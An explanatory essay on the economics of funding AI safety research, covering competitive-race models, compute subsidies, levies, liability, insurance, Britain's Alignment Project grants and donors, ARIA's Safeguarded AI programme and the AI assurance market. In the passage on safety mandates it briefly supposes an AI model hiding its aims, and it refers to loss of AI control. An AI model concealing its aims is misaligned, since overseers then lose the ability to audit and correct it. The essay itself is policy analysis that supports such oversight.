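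The most important result for a funder is that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. Below the critical number, extra resources make AGI safer because the companies put some of the money into safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A grant that a developer can spend as it likes could therefore do harm when there are more companies than the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see more promise, in some circumstances, in a competing government project that puts safety before speed. Such a project would build safer AGI if it won, and its presence could make private companies more careful.

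These conclusions depend mainly on the size of the prize for coming first. If second place paid nearly as well, a company would have little reason to sacrifice safety for a higher p. The model also assumes doom is equally bad for companies inside and outside the race. This is plausible for human extinction but much less plausible for a disaster that bankrupts one developer.

### Helping the leader or the developer behind

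Governments can also affect a race through the price of computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Two equations describe what they get for it:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 is a probability of 80%. The constants α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The important constant is θ (theta), which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Each developer weighs the value of winning safely against the damage from a disaster and what it spends on compute.

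Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds of safety rise by about 19%, from 4 to 4.8. If θ is 2, they fall by 29%, to 2.8, because the added performance lowers the odds more than the added safety compute raises them. More generally, cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely if θ exceeds α/β and less likely if θ is below it.

A government that can favour one developer must also decide which one to help. Jensen and his co-authors modelled a leader that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, then halved the compute price for one or the other. When θ was moderately high, helping the leader was better. A bigger lead put it under less pressure, so it could spend more on safety, whereas a stronger rival would have led both to skimp on safety. At still higher values, it was best to subsidise neither.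 When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the rival was better, because a wider gap would have led the rival to neglect safety.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody can compete with it and it can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy to the same developer may make disaster more likely. Creating a near-monopoly in a powerful technology also has political and economic drawbacks that the model does not include.

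Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire too. If one developer fears disaster more than its rival does, subsidising it may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the less careful rival instead may lead it to take fewer risks, and the careful developer won't sacrifice as much safety in response. In the paper, subsidising the careful developer is clearly better only when the two differ greatly in how hard they think safety is to achieve, and when only the winner can cause a disaster.

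Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so the results are regularities rather than theorems. They depend most on θ, which nobody has measured for systems that could cause a catastrophe. The subsidy also pays for compute that developers may use for either safety or performance. A grant restricted to safety research would be less dangerous, although the recipient could still move its own money from safety to performance.

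### Compute from customers or from capability research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mostly set aside rivalry and asked where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, a single AI company initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can change these shares during a "takeoff period", in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The regulator aims to minimise the probability of losing control of AI, but must keep customers' losses within a fixed budget and delay no advance by more than 12 months.

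If x is the share of compute for capability research, K the total compute and F the capability reached so far, capability advances at the pace

φ(F) × (x·K)^ε

The factor φ(F) reflects the help that stronger models give to research. In Gan's main scenario, ε is 1/2, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29%.

Taking compute for safety research from customers does not delay any capability advance. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed once capability research is finished. The better source depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If they would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute, the regulator should take the extra safety compute from customers alone. If they would end up with less, the regulator should also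 take some from capability research.

Slowing capability research can also raise the danger. Gan divides the hazard into step risk, which comes with each gain in capability however long the gain takes, and state risk, which builds up every month that a dangerous model is in use. Suppose the regulator moves a tenth of all compute from capability research to safety, which lowers the research share from 50% to 40%. Progress slows to about 89% of its earlier pace, so the company spends about 12% longer at each level of capability. Safety research has to cut the monthly risk by about 11% to keep state risk where it was. The same knowledge also lowers step risk, so a smaller cut is enough to keep the total hazard from rising. If state risk made up 60% of the hazard, for example, any cut below about 7% would leave catastrophe more likely than before the transfer. Moving compute to safety from customer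 use instead avoids this problem, as long as the safety work doesn't itself speed up capability research.

In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, and the regulator spends much of the extra safety compute early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These probabilities depend on assumed risks, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of the real danger.

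The answer depends most on what happens to the compute after the takeoff period. If all of capability research's share can go to customers, customers end up with 95% and should be the ones to give up compute, but if none of it can, they stay at 45%. The starting shares also matter. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. With shares like those, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less, even if customers could use all the compute it released. This makes the main scenario a weaker guide to policy, but it doesn't weaken the method of comparing the two sources.

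### Should rich developers pay instead?

In Gan's model the public pays nothing. It is hard to dispute that AI developers should bear the cost, since they are rich, create the risk and keep the profits. But being rich doesn't give a company a reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others. A developer with billions in the bank still compares project A's cost of 10 with a private return of 1. The government has to change that comparison or collect the money itself, and its options correct different failures.

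| Remedy | Failure it mainly corrects | What it leaves for public research money |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to third parties | Knowledge that helps rivals, and disasters larger than a company's assets |
| Levy on developers | None directly, since it changes who pays | All the research, which a public body still has to choose |
| Safety mandate | Rushing, and buyers' difficulty in judging safety | Ways to test for safety and to achieve it |
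| Compulsory insurance | Harm beyond a company's assets | Speculative research that doesn't affect premiums |

A **levy** meets the objection most directly, and Tsoy's model offers a good argument for one. The travel agencies would collectively gain from paying the provider for more safety data, but they don't make that payment when each bargains over its fees separately. A tax on the agencies could fund part of a subsidy to the provider, so the beneficiaries would pay and taxpayers would contribute less.

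The effect of a tax on safety depends on what the government taxes. A tax on compute raises its price, which in Jensen and colleagues' model makes a disaster less likely only if θ exceeds α/β. A tax on profits doesn't change the price of compute, but it takes resources from each company, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this harms safety when there are few competitors. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as saying "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

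Jensen and his co-authors cite earlier modelling by Han and co-authors, which found that both taxes and subsidies can reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. A government may also hesitate to tax its own developers because it fears losing ground to another country, and it may struggle to collect the tax from foreign developers. These problems don't defeat the case for a levy, but a levy only replaces general taxation as the source of the money. Somebody still has to decide how to divide it between projects, such as giving 9 to project A and nothing to project C.

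Liability can reduce the subsidy a project needs by raising the company's private return. Project B costs 10 and has a private return of 7. Suppose that it prevents harm to strangers for which a court would otherwise make the developer pay. If the developer expects to save at least 3 in damages, its private return reaches 10 and the minimum subsidy falls to zero. Project A would need a saving of 9. Liability can't produce that saving if most of the benefit comes from other developers using the results, because a company's own damages don't fall when its rivals avoid accidents.

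The company that is legally liable can also differ from the one that ultimately pays. In an extension of Tsoy's model, shifting part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the provider leaves safety and everyone's profits unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability works better when companies can prevent most of the accidents. When they can't, it mainly lowers profits, and safety spending may fall too.

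Whether liability can deter the worst disasters is disputed, since nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it can, if lawmakers design it well. The same kind of misalignment could cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and a company about to release a system can't reliably tell which is more likely. Fear of being sued over a survivable disaster would therefore make the company more careful about both. The argument is reasonable, but bankruptcy still limits how much a company can pay.

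A **safety mandate** is the best remedy for rushing because it also holds back a company's rivals. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that a company might therefore welcome regulation even if it isn't especially public-spirited. Voluntary agreements could in principle do the same, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that developers' common safety measures work in the long run.

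The legal minimum has to be set at the right level. In the earlier example, requiring a safety level of 150 from the travel agencies would not affect the close competitors, who already reach 173, but it would raise the looser competitors from 141 to 150, the best level for welfare. A very strict minimum could make the agencies give up their chatbots or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy assumes that auditors can measure safety accurately and that the regulator can enforce the rule perfectly. Nobody can yet measure some of the most important properties of advanced AI, such as whether a model is hiding its aims. A mandate creates demand for such measurements, but each developer would prefer that a rival pay to invent them. Public research funding can therefore make a mandate workable, so the two complement each other more than the objection suggests.

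**Compulsory insurance** is meant for companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. Suppose a developer worth 100 has a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 1. A safety measure that costs 2 and halves the risk would save society 5 and the developer 0.5, so the developer won't buy it.

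Now suppose the law requires full insurance, at a premium equal to the expected harm. If the insurer recognises the safety measure, the premium drops from 10 to 5 and the developer willingly spends 2. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the measure, the premium stays at 10 and the measure saves the developer nothing, compared with 0.5 without insurance. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard. Trout holds that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

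Insurers can do that by auditing a company, refusing to cover it, charging it less for good practice, or leaving it to bear part of each loss. Some have also paid for safety research. Critics point to insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or that rewarded box-ticking. Trout would therefore avoid a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits. He proposes a narrow one for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and would prefer a single specialised insurer that the leading developers own jointly. He would also forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, since the developer would then still bear the risk itself.

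He expects insurance to work best against catastrophes that harm non-customers, partly because optimistic founders tend to underrate such risks. But the insurer's assets are also limited. A catastrophe larger than those assets would leave victims unpaid, and the premium would again be too low to reflect the full harm. So research to prevent the largest disasters still needs public money, which a levy on developers could supply.

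## British grants for alignment research

Insurance and liability give companies little reason to pay for speculative research on the worst dangers of AI. In July 2025 the British government opened the Alignment Project, a fund for such research. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the fund, and other governments, charities and AI companies contribute. The fund started with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 grants.

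The fund had commercial as well as security aims from the start. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) justified it on national security grounds, but also promised that it would maintain Britain's competitive edge and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) repeated the point about trust when the fund grew.

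The commercial half of this argument can count against public funding. If customers would buy much more AI once it was better aligned, developers would have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. The commercial argument for public funding works only if customers' trust in one company affects their trust in the others, so that a scandal at one company reduces its rivals' sales and research at one increases sales for all. Such spillovers are plausible, but neither announcement offers evidence of how large they are.

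### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. The success rate of about 7% shows that many researchers wanted the money, but not how much of their work would not have happened without it.

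The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out how the selection worked.

1. Applicants sent a short outline of the problem, the expected results and the budget. The institute's "research sponsors", experts assigned to the proposals, judged its quality.
2. Each shortlisted applicant spent several weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.
3. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a Selection Board made the final decisions.

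The sponsors could not sit on the panel, because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. But they did review applications at the first stage, where about seven in eight failed. Of the applications that were shortlisted, nearly 60% received money. The sponsors therefore had a great deal of influence over which ideas were funded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests that proposals had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. None of them covers additionality, meaning whether the research would happen without the grant. The institute comes closest by asking applicants to explain in their budget why they need financial help. It is more direct in its smaller Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project. It asks those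 applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to its *Grants* page.

Every applicant will claim to meet that condition, so an official would need some evidence, such as a rejection from another funder. Schmidt Sciences, an American charity that also backs the Alignment Project, had already given more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Some of the 60 winners might have found money there, but the programme was too small to support most of them.

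### Full costs for universities, investors for companies

The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. These include salaries, computing and a share of overheads, but not lobbying or long-term capital spending. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. Grant holders can also receive cloud computing credits and regular advice from one of the institute's researchers.

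Paying the full cost is reasonable for a university, because it usually has little to sell at the end of such a project and the minimum subsidy is therefore close to the cost. But it would be wasteful for a company, as in project B, where the funder would pay 10 when 3 is enough.

The fund avoids most of this waste by treating companies differently. It gives grants to universities and non-profits, whereas a company may be offered venture capital, which is investment in exchange for part ownership. According to the government's launch announcement, private funders supply this capital to speed up "commercial alignment solutions". British subsidy law may also make a business ineligible for a grant if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public aid over three years.

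The division suits projects at the two extremes. A university can do work like project A on a grant, and an investor will finance a company to do work like project C. But nobody will invest 10 in project B to get 7 back, and the company that proposes it can expect a small grant at most. The fund could support such work by paying part of a company's costs, or by giving the project to a university that would publish the tool. Britain has a separate fund for companies that sell AI assurance, which may pay for some of this work.

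Private investors would also keep most of the profit from any successful company. This leaves no obvious way to apply Mazzucato's proposal that the public share in such profits, although the state is not providing the capital either.

Grant holders own what they invent, but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. This is a sensible condition for a fund that wants everybody to use the results. The rules on publication are looser: the clarification document leaves restrictions to be settled case by case, and notes that projects with venture capital may have commercial information to protect. The public case for funding a method is much weaker if it stays secret, because it then helps only its owner.

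The recommended project length is another weakness. The institute suggested four to six months for research it funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A six-month grant can pay for a test of an idea, but it can't support the long-term research that Nelson found companies lacked the patience to fund.

### Three of the funded projects

The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range of its grants. Their likely private returns differ a good deal.

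LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks the source and reliability of information on the web so that the system can separate fact from opinion. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which lets people inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with its own aims. Companies would pay for a model that handles sources well, but they have less reason to pay for one that avoids acting as an agent, because they want to sell agents that carry out long tasks.

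The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to AI. They plan to model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and how designers might influence its behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. This is the closest of the three to project A. Such a theory could help any regulator or developer, and it would be very hard to charge them for it.

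Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford team is testing a method that follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to predict the outcome and steer training towards better-aligned solutions.

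The Stanford project will also test whether a change to part of the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. AI companies want both, so the project has an obvious capability spillover. It may still be a good grant, since predictable training would be very valuable for safety. But none of the five selection tests requires the assessors to weigh that value against the spillover.

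### Who paid

The announcements don't say how much each backer gave. Some of the contributors have published figures of their own.

| Backer | Kind of money | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Company (cloud credits) | Up to £5 million |
| Canadian government | Public | Up to C$1 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and other British public bodies | Public | No separate figure |
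| Australian government | Public | No separate figure |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Company | No separate figure |
| Schmidt Sciences and other private funders | Charity or venture capital | No separate figure |

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and just under half of the £12 million increase. The announcements don't make clear whether the total includes Amazon's credits at their full value. If it does, the two companies provided nearly two-fifths of it. The credits probably cost Amazon less than their face value, because some of that computing time would otherwise have gone unsold. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also offered computing resources.

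Canada pledged C$1 million, which is about £500,000, or 2% of the total, at the exchange rate BetaKit used for the whole fund. The federal government's money passes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, described the money as reserved for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four Canadian projects would receive up to C$165,000 a year each.

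British taxpayers' share could be most of the remainder or a modest part of it, which affects whether the grants were good value for money. If the government put in £10 million and this attracted £17 million that would otherwise have gone to products, the grants were very good value. If the charities would have spent the same money on alignment research anyway, the government mostly gained a say in how they spent it.

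### Why a country pays for results that all can use

Britain can't keep the benefits of this research to itself, because developers in California and Beijing can use the published results as easily as those in London. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety with other global public goods, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting others pay.

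Some governments pay anyway. Blomquist and colleagues explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which one member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. If a research project costs 10 and would bring one country benefits worth 12, that country should pay for it alone, even if the rest of the world gains 100 and contributes nothing.

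Britain may well be in that position. If it had paid the whole £27 million, it would have spent about 40 pence per inhabitant. The research would be worth that much if it lowered the risk of a serious AI accident in Britain very slightly, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Countries can fund more projects by pooling their money. Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring each of two countries a benefit of 6. Neither would pay for it alone, but if each pays 5, both come out ahead by 1. Either country could end the project by withdrawing, so both have a reason to stay.

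The Alignment Project lacks this last safeguard because it consists of many separate grants. Split evenly among the 60 projects, £27 million comes to £450,000 each. If a country withdrew that much, roughly one project would go unfunded. The country would lose only a small part of that project's benefits, so it would still be tempted to free-ride.

Canada reduces the temptation by requiring that its money stay in Canada. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the knowledge safety research produces is open to all, but the specialists and computers it needs are not. By paying for its own researchers, Canada gains trained people whom other countries can't use at the same time. The drawback is that the money can't fund a better proposal from another country. Britain's announcements also emphasize national leadership, which suggests that a similar motive helped get the fund approved.

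Blomquist and colleagues see two problems with treating safety as a global public good. Some safety methods also make AI more capable, so a government that fears its rivals may prefer to keep those methods secret. And if safety is everybody's responsibility, the leading developers and the countries that host them may feel less responsible for it. The second problem is directly relevant to a fund that those developers contribute to.

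### What the companies' money changes

The most obvious effect of the companies' contributions is more research. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The cloud credits allow experiments that a university department couldn't afford. Taxpayers also pay less of the cost of research that will help the contributing companies.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's reasons for supporting outside research. Large developers are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but they have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue ideas that don't fit its own plans, in case today's methods stop working as AI advances. This is close to the economists' argument for public funding of basic research, but OpenAI would also benefit if others did the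 research partly at public expense.

OpenAI's contribution to the fund also shows that a company's private return on such research isn't always zero. OpenAI paid for results that its competitors can use, perhaps to learn from them and perhaps to improve its reputation. Google is not a listed backer, but it can still use whatever the grant holders publish. A company that gives to the fund therefore faces much the same free-riding problem as a government.

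The sums are small for companies of this size. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the money going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's gift of $7.5 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of that value. This is evidence that voluntary gifts can't replace public funding or a levy, but the 12 or so extra projects can still be useful.

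Influence over topics is a more serious concern. OpenAI says its money doesn't affect how the institute selects projects and only lets it fund more of those it has already vetted. The timing supports this for the first round, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift the following February. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the launch, and under the application guidance each funder may score proposals by its own criteria. A company could favour research that suits its products, or pass over a study likely to embarrass it. It isn't clear from the guidance whether any company has scored proposals.

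Company money might also influence which research questions the fund chooses. The fund supports research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions are based on the assumption that companies will go on building more powerful systems. A researcher who wanted to study whether a particular kind of system should be built at all would struggle to fit the call, although the fund does accept non-technical proposals that match its priorities. A fund for alignment research would probably have chosen the same questions without any company money, so the choice is weak evidence of influence.

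The published rules on conflicts of interest give little detail. According to the clarification document, the institute considers conflicts from the first stage onwards to keep the assessment fair. Neither that document nor the application guidance defines a conflict, names the members of the Selection Board or explains when someone must withdraw from a decision.

Alignment research is a small field, so the fund's advisers may have ties to applicants or AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute lists Bengio among the experts who advise on the fund's direction and research focus, and his own organisation, LawZero, won a grant. Transformer noted that another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. A third, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The rules don't give advisers a vote on individual grants, and there is no sign that any of them acted improperly. Excluding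 leading experts as advisers would be foolish, but the fund could easily publish a rule on when they must step aside.

The institute also depends on these companies for access to their models. It tests advanced AI systems and informs policymakers about their dangers, and it tells job applicants that it has priority access to the best models. A company that supplies both access and part of a grant budget could withhold both if it were displeased. The risk is limited because the gifts pay for outside researchers and not for the institute's own testers, so testing could continue if OpenAI stopped giving. But an official hoping for a second gift might hesitate to fund a study of the donor's failures.

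Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) raised a related question of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its digital affairs without depending on foreign suppliers. All four large companies backing the fund are American.

Refusing company money would remove these problems, but taxpayers would have to make up the difference or accept fewer grants. It would be better to pool the gifts before selection begins and bar donors from scoring proposals. A compulsory levy would also prevent companies from threatening to withdraw their contributions.

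### A larger bet on mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. It had already started a bigger programme of its own, Safeguarded AI, worth about £59 million, which sought mathematical guarantees that an AI system would behave safely.

Suppose an AI system is to control part of a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as the current in a cable exceeding a limit. The system may act only if it supplies a proof that, according to the model, its action won't break this rule. A short, reliable program checks the proof, so nobody has to understand or trust the AI that produced it.

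Such a guarantee is stronger than a good test result because it covers every situation that the model can represent, but it depends on the model being accurate. If a storm damages a cable in a way that the engineers left out of the model, the proof does not apply. Writing such a model is already hard for a power grid, and nobody knows how to write down everything that matters for an assistant that deals with people all day.

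The original plan was to work on the mathematics, train AI systems that could use it, and run trials in industry to show that the approach had commercial value. Applications for the industrial part opened in August 2024, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions*. ARIA later changed the programme's direction.

Public money can be justified for an early industrial trial of a safer controller, because other industries learn from it whether the method works, while the first user bears the risk that it doesn't. This doesn't justify subsidizing the tenth controller. By then companies can judge the savings for themselves, and a grid operator that saves money with the controller should buy it without a subsidy. Funding that purchase would be like paying for project C.

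The two programmes also spread their risks differently. Every part of Safeguarded AI serves a single outcome, as in one of Mazzucato's missions, so much of the investment will fail at once if mathematical guarantees prove impractical for advanced AI. The Alignment Project spread a smaller sum over 60 projects in fields from economics to cognitive science, so one project's failure is little evidence that the others will fail. But separate grants of up to £1 million are unlikely to add up to a complete working system. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, expected the two programmes to complement each other and hoped that the Alignment Project would also support mathematically rigorous work.

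### After the first round

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the government both promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications then. By August the institute stated on its site *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason there for the change.

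If the new grants go only to academics, as the wording suggests, they will come without venture capital for companies. They may also be simpler to run and raise fewer questions about donors. The gap in funding is a bigger problem for researchers. A university that hired somebody on a one-year grant has to find new money or let that person go, and specialists who leave for an AI company may not come back.

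The institute also has a ready supply of proposals. It told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their work and apply again in a later round. Of the 101 shortlisted proposals, 41 went unfunded after the institute's experts had spent weeks helping to improve them. Funding all 41 at the first round's average grant would cost about £18 million. Some presumably weren't good enough to fund, but identifying the good ones would take far less work than asking 800 teams to start again.

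## British support for the AI assurance market

While the Alignment Project gave its grants to universities and non-profits, the British government set up another fund to help a young industry grow. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and three other measures for companies that check AI systems they neither built nor use. The minister responsible, Feryal Clark, wrote that a world-leading assurance market would increase confidence in AI, drive growth and attract businesses to Britain.

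### Why careful auditors lose business

A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans can't easily tell whether the system is safe, so it may pay for an audit. But it can't easily judge the audit's quality either. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes what such ignorance does to a market, using the example of used cars, whose sellers know which ones are bad while the buyers don't.

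Suppose two auditors offer to check the hospital's system. The thorough one spends 70 on the work, and its report is worth 100 to the hospital because it will catch most of the dangerous faults. The quick one spends 20, and its report is worth 30.

If the hospital could tell a thorough audit from a quick one, it would pay up to 100 for the thorough one, and the thorough auditor would profit. Since it can't, it offers 65, the average value of an audit. At that price, the thorough auditor would lose 5 on every job, while the quick one would make 45. So the thorough auditor closes down or starts doing quick audits too. Hospitals eventually learn that every audit is a quick one, and they offer no more than 30.

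Starting with a larger share of thorough auditors wouldn't prevent this. If six in ten were thorough, the average audit would be worth 72, which covers a thorough auditor's costs. But each thorough auditor could still save 50 by cutting corners, and its customers wouldn't notice.

Reputation does less to keep quality up in AI assurance than in many other markets, because a dangerous fault in an AI system may not show for years. Buyers also know little about what they are buying. Research for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found that only 35% of people in industry were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The department also cited research by the World Privacy Forum, which found that about 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics. This suggests that customers aren't weeding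 out bad products, though it doesn't prove that those tools miss dangers.

A certificate would help if it were too hard for careless auditors to get. Suppose it costs a thorough auditor 10, which brings their total costs to 80, and they can charge up to 100. A careless auditor makes at most 10 without a certificate and could make 80 with one, so they would pay up to 70 to get it. The certificate therefore has to cost a careless auditor more than 70, or be impossible to get without thorough work.

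Cash subsidies do less to help thorough auditors compete. If the government paid a thorough auditor and a quick one 10 per audit each, the thorough one could stay in business at a price of 65, but the quick one would get the same subsidy, so cutting corners would still save 50.

### Four barriers and their remedies

DSIT identified four barriers to a good assurance market and proposed a remedy for each. Public funding can do much more to reduce some of these barriers than others.

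| Barrier | Remedy | What public money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: buyers can't tell good services from bad | A professional code of ethics, and perhaps certification later | Pay for ways to measure quality |
| Skills: few people combine knowledge of AI, law and auditing | A framework of the skills needed | Pay for training once the framework exists |
| Information: clients withhold data and models | A map of what auditors need, then guidelines | Pay for secure ways of sharing, but not make anyone share |
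| Innovation: new AI systems need new tests | Grants from the fund | Pay for the research directly |

The department considered three ways to ensure quality, which were certifying people, certifying audit procedures and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with people because technical standards for AI are unfinished and a certified procedure can quickly go out of date. Certification is also slow. One well-known cyber security scheme took six months to a year on average.

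These are good reasons, but a qualification only proves that somebody can do a thorough audit. The quick auditor may know how to do one and still skip it to save 50. Certifying procedures and then making spot checks would deal with that more directly, once there are procedures worth certifying.

Work on professional standards has started slowly. A consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June 2026 with a year to write a voluntary code, a skills framework and the map of auditors' information needs (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). All three were still in progress in September (techUK, *One year on*, 2026).

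Auditor training suffers from a more ordinary market failure. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for DSIT found that assurance companies mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A company that trains an auditor loses its investment when a rival hires that person, so each company has reason to train fewer auditors than the market needs. Public money could correct this. DSIT decided to define the skills auditors need before considering whether to pay for courses, which is sensible while nobody is sure what the courses should teach.

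Funding can help least with access to information. A developer may refuse to show an auditor its training data because it fears leaks, or because it would rather focus on selling the product. A grant to the auditor changes neither motive. Technical work can reduce the fear of leaks. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, have tried secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a model without exposing it. But a developer that doesn't want an audit will agree to one only if the law or an important customer requires it.

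### The argument from growth

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) made the economic case for such a programme a year before the roadmap, in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. They argue that AI could save hospitals, businesses and public services a great deal of money, but that these organisations will hold back from using it as long as they distrust it. Better assurance would remove this obstacle. Potential suppliers of assurance are also holding back, because they don't know what the law will require, which tests developers will want, or whether customers will appear before their money runs out. A government can reduce all three uncertainties by announcing its standards early, sharing the cost of early research and rewarding results.

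They also saw a chance to win a large export market. Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, had forecast that worldwide sales of AI assurance technology would reach $276 billion by 2030. If Britain took 8.5% of that, the same share it had of the cyber security market, its companies would earn almost $24 billion a year.

The argument about trust is stronger than the one about exports. When a reliable test leads a hospital to adopt a useful system, patients also benefit, and the test's inventor can't charge them for it. The export argument depends on a forecast that looks far too high. Sales were $1.6 billion in 2023 and would have to more than double every year for seven years to reach it. The forecast also covers much more than audits, including alignment techniques, security hardware and labels for AI-generated content.

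Another objection is that the industry has been growing without the fund. DSIT counted 84 specialised assurance companies in 2024, compared with 17 in a government study the year before, and noted high levels of venture capital. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has pointed out that companies already have commercial reasons to buy assurance, such as avoiding a costly public failure (Computer Weekly, *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*). But DSIT described market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak.

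Investors will pay for a tool that a bank would buy this year, and a grant for it would resemble a grant to project C. They have less reason to pay for ways of testing systems that hardly anyone uses yet, or for methods that any rival could copy, so a fund that wants to make a difference should concentrate on those.

As well as grants, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted a three-year plan to make safety standards mandatory where the risks are significant, for instance in critical infrastructure. They expected this to create demand for assurance, as emissions standards did for clean technology. The government adopted the grants, but its roadmap has no timetable for mandatory standards.

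Mandatory audits could replace some of the grants, because a testing tool like project B needs no subsidy once the law creates enough demand for it. But requiring audits too early could make them worse, because companies would look for the cheapest audit that satisfies the law, and quick auditors would get most of the business. Regulators first need a way to tell thorough audits from quick ones.

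### What the market figures measure

The government's main evidence that assurance is a promising industry comes from *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The department commissioned the firm to estimate the market's size and suggest how to help it grow. Frontier Economics found 524 firms selling assurance products and services in Britain. They employed about 12,600 people and produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what a business produces minus what it buys in to produce it.

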